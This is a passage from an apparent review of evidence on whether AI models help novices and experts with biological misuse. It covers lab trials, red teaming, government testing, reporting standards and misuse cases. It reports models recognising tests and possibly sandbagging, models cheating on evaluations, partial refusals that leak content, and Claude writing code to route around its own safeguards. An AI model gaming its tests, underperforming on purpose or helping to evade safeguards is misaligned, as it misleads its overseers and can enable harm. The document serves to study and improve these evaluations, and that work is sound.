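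The team added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. Choosing a method at that stage gives researchers more freedom to find a pattern, although several versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates. The 1.42 estimate applies to a single task, while the estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so general discouragement probably does not explain the change. Both also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These opinions are useful for finding out what went wrong, but they are a poor measure of uplift, since the AI group did better at cell culture than the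 control group even as its confidence in the models fell.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to get harmless bacteria to take up a gene and make a protein from it, a task that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

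Three of the five people with AI completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about one time in four.

The results after two attempts are unclear. One more person in each group succeeded on the second try, which should bring the totals to four with AI and two without, but the paper reports three without AI. Staff also helped people who were stuck, so even correct totals would not show what novices can do by themselves.

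The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed the volunteers down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical power, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They are right that a success rate alone does not explain why people fail. But large differences between people are also the reason to use large groups, because with only five people in each, one talented volunteer in the AI group can produce a difference that looks like uplift.

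Their advice on choosing tasks is more convincing. If most of the control group can do a task, AI has little room to improve the results, so they recommend a task that almost nobody can do without AI. They also recommend dividing it into parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. Active Site's trial shows why dividing tasks matters. Its core tasks were hard enough for the control group, but they were nearly as hard for the AI group, and most of the useful evidence came from the smaller steps.

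### How small gains combine

Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a novice has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance roughly doubles to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But a trial of any single step would need about 350 people per group to detect that ten-point rise reliably.

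People worried about AI can use this example to argue that a series of disappointing trials could hide a large effect. Sceptics can point out that five out of six novices would still fail with AI, and argue that one very hard step would keep overall success low. If the fifth step takes manual skill that only 5% of novices have, and AI cannot teach it, then raising the success rate on each of the other four steps from 60% to 70% increases the overall chance of success from 0.6% to 1.2%.

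The steps in real lab work are not independent, mainly because people differ. Someone careful enough to succeed at one task is more likely to succeed at the next. In Active Site's trial, people had to get cell culture working before they could attempt virus production, so finishing the core tasks mostly meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both. Instead, five people did so without AI and four did so with it.

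Hong and colleagues also found that people with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but earlier biology experience made no clear difference.

When people who succeed at one step tend to succeed at the others, multiplying the success rates for each step underestimates overall success, but small gains at each step compound less. In the extreme case, the same 60% of people succeed at every step without AI, and the same 70% do with it, so AI makes success only 1.17 times as likely.

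Retries have a similar effect. If novices get two independent tries at each step, their overall chance of success is about 42% without AI and 62% with it. The absolute gain is larger than with one try, but the ratio between the two chances falls from about 2.2 to 1.5. A patient attacker might therefore succeed more often than an eight-week trial suggests, with or without AI.

### Why laboratory results lag behind desk results

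In Zhang and colleagues' desk trial, AI roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer. Active Site found no effect near that size. Both trials used models from the same generation, so the models' age does not explain the difference, though it may limit how well either result applies today.

#### Tacit knowledge

Sceptics explain this by saying that written advice cannot replace practice. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship. The red button at Los Alamos fits this view, since a person in the room would have seen at once that it did not exist. The popularity of YouTube fits it too, since a novice can watch somebody do the work there.

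Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. If YouTube videos can teach part of a skill, the skill is easier to pass on than sceptics suggest. But a novice who already has the videos gains less from a chatbot.

The results for individual tasks do not fit the sceptics' explanation well. Cell culture depends on keeping everything sterile and judging the health of cells by eye, so it should have been especially hard to learn without a teacher. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded at it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI helped least with cloning, which includes a lot of computer work.

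#### Wrong advice

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what had happened in the cloning task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on participants' choice of which pieces of DNA to join, an early decision they could make entirely at a computer.

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 29 had a plan that could have worked. The notebooks showed that 27 of the others used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four chose the right pieces but the wrong method for joining them. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29. The original analysis counted 56 people as having made the right choice, although many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. That count implies a success rate of only 21%, which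 made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle.

This is good evidence that bad advice held novices back, but 41% may overstate how often the rest of the group would have succeeded with a workable plan. People who noticed a model's mistake, or asked it better questions, may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Practical difficulties mattered too, since 17 of the 29 had a workable plan and still failed.

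By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the share of the AI group who completed the cloning task, from 16% to 32%. This assumes that all 60 would have started with a workable plan and that 41% of them would have succeeded, which is about 25 of the group's 77 people. If completion of all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from about 5% to 11%. That would be a serious change, but the trial was probably too small to detect it.

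Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which seems likely, at least for cloning. But novices would still have to recognise good advice and carry it out, and only another trial can show how often they would.

#### Inexperienced users

One of the researchers who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong. If participants used the models badly, the trial would underestimate what a more practised user could do.

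The trial provides little direct support for this explanation. People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. But people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group much more training in using the models and comparing it with a group that had only the basic introduction.

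Novices may also ask less precise questions than the experts who write exams, and may be slower to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues think this could explain why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped their participants.

#### Physical obstacles

Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and free materials. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Ho and Berg cite virology experts who describe the necessary laboratories as expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. They warn that a trial which supplies the infrastructure may overestimate real-world uplift.

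Participants also never had to combine their results into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than much real cloning. These differences probably made success easier in both groups. They would exaggerate the effect of AI only if AI helps less with the omitted steps than with the tested ones, which nobody has measured. For example, a model might be quite useful for planning purchases or fitting out a room but unable to get a supplier to approve an order.

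Ho and Berg also explain why a trial could underestimate uplift. A real attempt could last much longer than eight weeks, and the people involved might be more determined than students working for an hourly wage.

#### The people tested

Someone with a biology degree and access to a laboratory might need help with only one or two difficult steps, and so may be more likely than a complete novice to misuse AI successfully. The trial gives some reassurance about beginners using mid-2025 models, but very little about trained people.

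### Newer models and experienced scientists

As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models has public results, but one is under way or recently finished. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to an AI safety research fellowship, mentions a new novice study from 2026 and says Active Site expects to have the study's chat logs, notebook entries and task results ready for fellows to analyse.

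Even a larger effect may be hard to detect in that study. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. Distinguishing 7% from 5% would take about 2,200 people per group. A similar trial could detect an increase to 25%, but the researchers will probably have to rely on intermediate steps again to detect anything smaller.

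There is also no public laboratory trial that compares experienced scientists with and without AI. In OpenAI's cloning study, trained scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions, but no second group tried to improve the procedure without it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That report covers how scientists use AI in general, so it cannot replace a controlled trial.

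According to METR, expert trials are harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit than students, success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and research closer to real threats needs stricter oversight. METR recommends piloting such trials now, so that researchers can improve the methods before they urgently need the answers. MATS lists expert uplift only as an area that Active Site is considering.

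Active Site has suggested extending its approach to PhD students and to chemical synthesis. No public laboratory trial has measured uplift in chemistry at any level of experience, so the small desk trials are the best available evidence on how much AI helps people in that field.

Staffing is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Finding people to run the 2025 trial was harder than funding it, and the trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Once researchers have recruited the participants, letting them use another model adds little to the cost.

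Active Site is also considering building a computer simulation of the laboratory from the records of real participants, which would be a cheaper way to test new models. A person or an AI agent would choose each step, and the simulation would return a result based on what happened to participants who had made similar choices. Researchers could run it as soon as a new model came out. They could check its accuracy by comparing its predictions with the results of real trials that its designers had not used. For now, they could check it only for novices, because there are no trials of experienced scientists to compare it with.

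## Expert probing and outside testing before release

Laboratory trials take many months, but outside testers may get a new model only a week or two before the public does. In that time they can run exams and agent tasks, and let specialists question the model however they like. Developers call this questioning *red teaming* when the specialists try to get what an attacker would want. The Frontier Model Forum sees outside testers as useful for confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods and supplying expertise the developer lacks.

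### What specialists can find

A fixed test covers only what its writers thought to ask about. A specialist can follow up an odd answer, notice when a refusal still contains half of what the user wanted, or judge a research plan that has no answer key.

To assess GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Three of its staff, who had PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology, spent about 22 hours talking to these versions.

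SecureBio found that the models usually withheld practical detail on high-risk topics and moved the conversation to general concepts. But some refusals still contained useful information, which a test that only counted refusals would have missed. In one agent task, planning a protein-design project, the model nominally refused in every run but still earned points because the "alternative" it offered met many of the criteria for the original request.

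The conversations also gave a better sense of the model's scientific judgement. Given the samples and the aim of a real study, the model proposed experiments that largely matched follow-up work the researchers had done but not published. It could not have memorised that work, although the next steps may have been fairly obvious to anyone in the field. Another time, it misread a paper and kept defending the false conclusion until the expert pointed out the mistake. An exam would have recorded one wrong answer without showing that the error could persist, which matters more for a novice who wouldn't notice it.

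SecureBio concluded that a model that discusses concepts but not procedures probably gives novices little help, but may help experienced people find the bottlenecks in a project. This is plausible, but the experts had no comparison group, so it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of uplift. SecureBio also did not systematically try to break the safeguards and was unsure whether they would hold against a highly motivated user.

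### Why most findings stay private

Publishing a detailed account of what a model revealed would give every reader the same information. SecureBio's public report therefore quotes one of GPT-5.5's partial refusals with the user's objective and the recommended tools replaced by brackets. OpenAI wrote three attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, to test the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. It showed the scenarios to selected outsiders but not to the public.

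Expert probing gives readers a verdict but little of the evidence behind it. A statement that "the experts were not worried" lacks the question count and expert baseline that usually accompany an exam score. How much weight the verdict deserves depends on who the experts were, how long they spent testing and which version of the model they used. Testers can publish those details even when they have to withhold the experts' conversations with the model.

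### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is the most recent detailed example of outside biological testing, and it led to a change before release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides revised versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
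| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its findings |

OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same model. Some had the full safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Another had its classifiers switched off but kept its trained refusals. A *railfree* variant had neither. By comparing the variants, SecureBio could distinguish the model's knowledge from the effects of its trained refusals and classifiers.

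SecureBio found no clear jump in biological capability. Its most important finding was a drop in refusals for one high-risk class of requests. Earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused every such request, even with their classifiers off, but the first comparable variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused them all.

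In the variants with full safeguards, classifiers had blocked these requests throughout. The lapse still mattered because users can sometimes get past classifiers, and OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers. If the classifiers miss 1% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 98% of those, about one dangerous request in 5,000 gets through. If the model refuses only 2%, about one in 100 does. These figures assume that the two layers fail independently, which OpenAI tries to achieve by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

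An outsider with access to only the finished product would have seen every request refused and missed the problem, which is a strong argument for giving testers versions with some of the safeguards removed. A benchmark, not an expert's conversation, exposed the lapse, so open-ended probing is better as an addition to fixed tests than as a replacement for them.

The 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence for the fix than it seems, because SecureBio measured the improvement with the same benchmark that had exposed the problem. A high refusal rate on requests that OpenAI had no reason to anticipate would be better evidence that the fix works more generally.

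SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, compared with a week in the April assessment. It also had a railfree variant, whereas both versions of GPT-5.5 tested in April had kept their trained refusals. Two of the three experts struggled to find out how much GPT-5.5 knew about their specialities because it kept declining to answer. The early report in October was also useful, because it reached OpenAI 18 days before release.

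### Asking for new threats

OpenAI also ran a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to elicit sensitive, non-public information about existing and new biological threats from a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. They worked in a secure setting, and OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. Turner quotes the experts' verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

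Two experts could have shown that the model has this ability with one convincing example, but showing that it doesn't is much harder. If one conversation in 50 would produce a dangerous idea, 20 conversations would produce none about two times in three. Two people from the same field may also share assumptions about which ideas are new or workable.

The result is also limited because the pilot's prompts imitated an attacker without expertise, while OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts. Someone who supplied promising ideas and criticised the model's answers might get much more from it. A follow-up could let experts use everything they know, then ask other specialists to grade the resulting ideas without knowing which came from the model. The pilot still gives some reassurance, because the model had not been trained to refuse, so trained refusals can't explain its poor performance.

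### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the government's science and technology department. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading AI systems over two years, in areas including biology, chemistry and cyber.

AISI's broadest public findings on biology and chemistry are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI gave models and human specialists sets of questions in each subject. The specialists, who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI found that leading models had far surpassed the expert level in biology and that chemistry was "fast catching up". The chemistry result is useful because there is little public evidence on the subject, although it was a year old by December 2026.

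AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports an advantage of up to 90% in troubleshooting, though the typical advantage may have been much smaller.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes internal AISI studies in which novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI took this as a sign that some of the barriers around risky research "are eroding". Although this seems to conflict with Active Site's laboratory trial, the two results can both be true, since a few of Active Site's novices also completed the core tasks, some with AI and some without.

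AISI's newer public work on biology is narrower. In October 2026, it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, which is also the subject of SecureBio's ReproBAIT. AISI also studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed sensitive data before training. It found that this safeguard was effective and selective but might not last if someone trained the model further.

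The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2024, CAISI and AISI, both then under earlier names, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI also works on testing methods, including draft practices for automated benchmarks (NIST, 2026). NIST's wider AI consortium includes a group on chemical and biological security, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026).

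A government can also affect a release without publishing any test results. OpenAI showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launching them in June 2026. It then limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI rated the models High in both cyber and biology, so the request is not clear evidence that the government was concerned about biology.

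Government testers depend heavily on the companies they test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

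AISI evidently continued to cooperate with OpenAI. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which would have required OpenAI's help. Both models broke into a simulated company network that had no planted weakness.

### How testing can miss a capability

The simplest way to miss a capability is to give the model too little help. AISI found that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes both its measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a successful one, which is often easy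 with software and much harder with a laboratory plan.

Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a limited model, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody tried hard to overcome. A good check is to test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on two predictive tests. On predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the version without refusals scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On predicting which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, they scored 0.45 and 0.42. All four scores were well below OpenAI's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so refusals do not explain why the model fell short.

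Testers who have only a short time with a model can easily miss rare behaviour. In April, SecureBio's experts had an average of about seven hours each, which they divided between two versions of the model and many areas of biology. The developer may also change the model between testing and release. Testing just before release can come too late to catch problems inside the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

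A model's behaviour can also change after release. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful to legitimate biologists, but repeated testing could also reveal a safeguard getting weaker.

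A more awkward problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz worried that it had affected the biology results. Testers will overestimate a model's safeguards if it is more cautious when it suspects a test, and underestimate its capabilities if it deliberately performs badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

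Switching off a model's refusals does not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because the model may still recognise a test. Scores alone are also hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two of SecureBio's exams, which could reflect sandbagging or ordinary variation between models. AISI has used an *auditing game*, an exercise in which testers look for sandbagging, to compare ten methods of detecting it.

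Some errors make models look more capable than they are. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI found a similar flaw in its protein-binding test. It had not told the models that each set contained only one correct protein, but some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra worked this out from the name of a software setting. OpenAI discovered the leak by reading records of what the models had done, and decided to retire the test partly because of it. Reading such records is slow, but it can expose false successes and failures caused by a faulty tool rather than a lack of ability.

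### Reporting standards

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard that gives developers a checklist of what to disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. Twenty-three experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies advised on its development.

| Part of the checklist | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The harm in question, and any score that would rule a capability in or out |
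| Test design and marking | The number and type of questions, and how graders mark them |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison with people | Who took the test and under what conditions |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

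Model reports from spring 2025 fell well short of the criteria in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which scored them separately for each test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. Every criterion counts equally in these scores, although omitting which safeguards were active could mislead readers far more than omitting a sample question.

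STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test could still meet its criteria if the report is thorough. The criteria also cover benchmarks but not red teaming, whose conclusions are the hardest for outsiders to check.

AEF-1 concerns how independent testers work, so it covers some of what STREAM leaves out. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest. As SecureBio applies the standard, testers ask for a version of the model close to the public release and another without safety training. They disclose their funding and never accept payment that depends on the results. They choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. The developer may ask them to remove confidential business information but cannot use this to hide poor results. If testers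 withhold something, they state whether it materially affects their conclusions.

SecureBio adds some rules of its own. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on its other tasks. A large gap would suggest that the other tasks had leaked. SecureBio also publishes corrections to its reports.

These are sensible rules, but SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and two of its researchers helped write STREAM. SecureBio then reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1. A review by someone outside this small group would be more credible. Disclosure rules also can't remove testers' dependence on developers, who can decide not to invite a critical tester back.

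Better reporting would also make it easier to see why results differ. OpenAI's own test rated 94% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses to the most severe biology prompts as safe. After the model's limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER and found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. Both figures could be right, because the prompts were different and a response can be safe without being a refusal, but a reader who saw only one would be misled. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, has started a working group on comparing such results. NTI (2026) treats each result as a measurement of a whole system, including its prompts, settings, tools and safeguards, under a particular procedure.

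### Openness and the hazard of publishing

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work, but repeating a test of dangerous biology could mean repeating the dangerous part. Government evaluators discussed this problem in early 2026, and AISI recorded that the question of what to share was still open.

If developers alone decide what is too dangerous to publish, they can also hide weak methods or embarrassing results. McCaslin and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's years of obscuring worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. They propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

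This is a reasonable compromise if the independent body sees enough evidence to disagree and can publish its disagreement. An institute that needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model may hesitate to disagree or to say so publicly.

Much of the information missing from public reports would pose little risk if published. An attacker would learn almost nothing from how many hours experts spent with a model, which version they used, who paid them or how sure they were of their findings. Developers and testers should publish these details by default.

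Findings about safeguards also call for different treatment from findings about biology. Security researchers who discover a software flaw often tell the company privately, wait for a fix and then publish. SecureBio did much the same with a lapse in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, telling OpenAI in October and the public in December. This approach works for safeguards because developers can repair them. Specialists who draw a harmful biological idea out of a model have good reason to keep the details private indefinitely, because nobody can fix the problem once the idea is public.

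## Misuse seen in deployed systems

Once a model is public, its developer can look for real attackers and learn who asks for help and what they want it for. The developer cannot learn this from exams or trials before release, when testers can only imitate an attacker.

### How developers watch for misuse

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles misuse of ChatGPT. Classifiers and other automated systems scan conversations and flag suspicious ones. Trained staff read the flagged messages in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The document is mainly about violence, but OpenAI's usage policies also forbid weapons development.

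Human review is necessary because real attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a biological attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people.

Single messages are also hard to judge. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI worked with biology and security experts to map how someone might misuse its models, and concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with the models. It therefore looks for patterns of prolonged use instead of trying to block every worrying question. This gives investigators some time if the person stays with one service and the company keeps the records.

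### Anthropic's five biological cases

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns other harms, such as hacking and fraud, but five cases are biological. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had publicly shared evidence of this kind before.

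| Case | What Anthropic found | What its biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller platform | A service gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. One request was for help with a grant application for risky virus research. | Blocked the request |
| Virus researcher | One person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, planning experiments and analysing data. | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models |
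| Second reseller | More than a dozen customers shared an account. One drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. | Did not block the work |
| First toxin project | A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude for work with a stated medical aim. | Mostly did not interfere |
| Second toxin project | A researcher in a national programme told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. | Mostly did not interfere |

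The first case is the only one in which Anthropic credits a classifier with starting the investigation. The classifier had blocked the request, but staff looked further because the grant application seemed to come from civilian researchers while the work was planned for a military institute. In the second reseller's case, investigators traced logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

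Everyone in the five cases had evaded those regional restrictions, so a scientist doing the same toxin research from a permitted country might not have attracted attention.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that hid users' locations, and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days, which suggests that bans mostly delay determined operators. The developer then changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the change as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

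None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The virus researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that they gave limited, mainly clerical help. The second reseller's customer used the much newer Claude Opus 5. The absence of Fable and Mythos is mildly encouraging about the safeguards but weak evidence about what people want, since the general public cannot use some of the Mythos models.

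### Telling research from weapons work

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It couldn't determine their intent from their conversations because the research was dual use. A capable group would describe its work as medicine. People who openly say they want to kill are easier to identify, but Anthropic thinks they are often less sophisticated.

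Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The grounds for suspicion in the five cases were therefore mostly circumstantial: a military institute, state funding, a disguised location or a vague progress report. Each has innocent explanations. For example, scientists in a country where Claude is blocked have to disguise their location to use it for anything, including cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

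The cases are good evidence that trained scientists in state-linked programmes want American AI models for dual-use research and will go to some trouble to get them. They do not show that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not take them as a sign of an imminent threat. The laboratory trials offer little reassurance about these scientists because the trials tested novices.

### What Anthropic can no longer rule out

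Anthropic writes that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models.

Anthropic's decision in 2025 to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards was about novices recreating known weapons, not about specialists, so it does not necessarily conflict with this.

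The new statement also does not say that current models provide such help. Anthropic considers the evidence uncertain, which is consistent with its own trials. In those trials, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview wrote better plans, but none of the plans was complete. Anthropic has responded by restricting a wide range of dual-use biology questions on its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

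### Questions to ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges reportedly judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It had no legal duty to do so, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

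If the account is right, ChatGPT's safeguards failed in some of these conversations. The resulting danger is harder to judge, because some of the users may have been novelists, students or people testing the chatbot, and those who got accurate advice may have been unable to follow it or able to find it elsewhere. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers credible real-world dangers to the police. Without seeing the cases, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff rightly judged that these users posed no such danger or set the threshold for referral too high.

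OpenAI seems to refer people to the police much more often than it used to. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 referrals in three months. An earlier Journal report put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. The increase could reflect more threats, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. The 2026 figure covers possible violence of all kinds, and OpenAI did not say whether any of the cases involved biology.

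OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Its *Trust & transparency* page already lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. If OpenAI also published how many biology conversations staff reviewed and how many users they banned or referred, outsiders would learn much more than they can from "hundreds".

### Police and court cases

Investigators can use a chat log to prove that a suspect asked a chatbot for help, but it is harder to prove that the chatbot helped, because they also need to know whether its answers were right, whether the suspect acted on them, and whether a book or search engine would have worked just as well.

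The publicly reported case closest to a biological attack comes from India, where police arrested a doctor accused of planning to use a plant toxin in crowded parts of major cities. Inc., a business magazine, cites an Indian Express report that officials had recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. This suggests the doctor tried to use ChatGPT in the plot. But people plotted with plant toxins long before chatbots existed, and a doctor has more relevant training than most people, so the plot might have gone as far without ChatGPT.

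A man from Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him (PowerTalk 1460, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). The allegation concerns one intended victim. If the case reaches trial, the court may examine the chatbot's answers as well as the questions, which would make the case unusually informative.

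The evidence is somewhat more detailed for conventional weapons. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) describes an Indian charge sheet alleging that a man linked to a deadly car bombing used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets. He also allegedly ran field tests, so even here it's difficult to tell how much he learned from the chatbot and how much by trial and error.

None of these cases establishes that a chatbot made a chemical or biological attack possible.

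### How refusals change after release

Only developers can read their users' conversations, but outsiders can test a public model's safeguards as often as they like. SecureBio does this with BioTIER, the set of 542 prompts on which it found GPT-5.6 Sol too permissive. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

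| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
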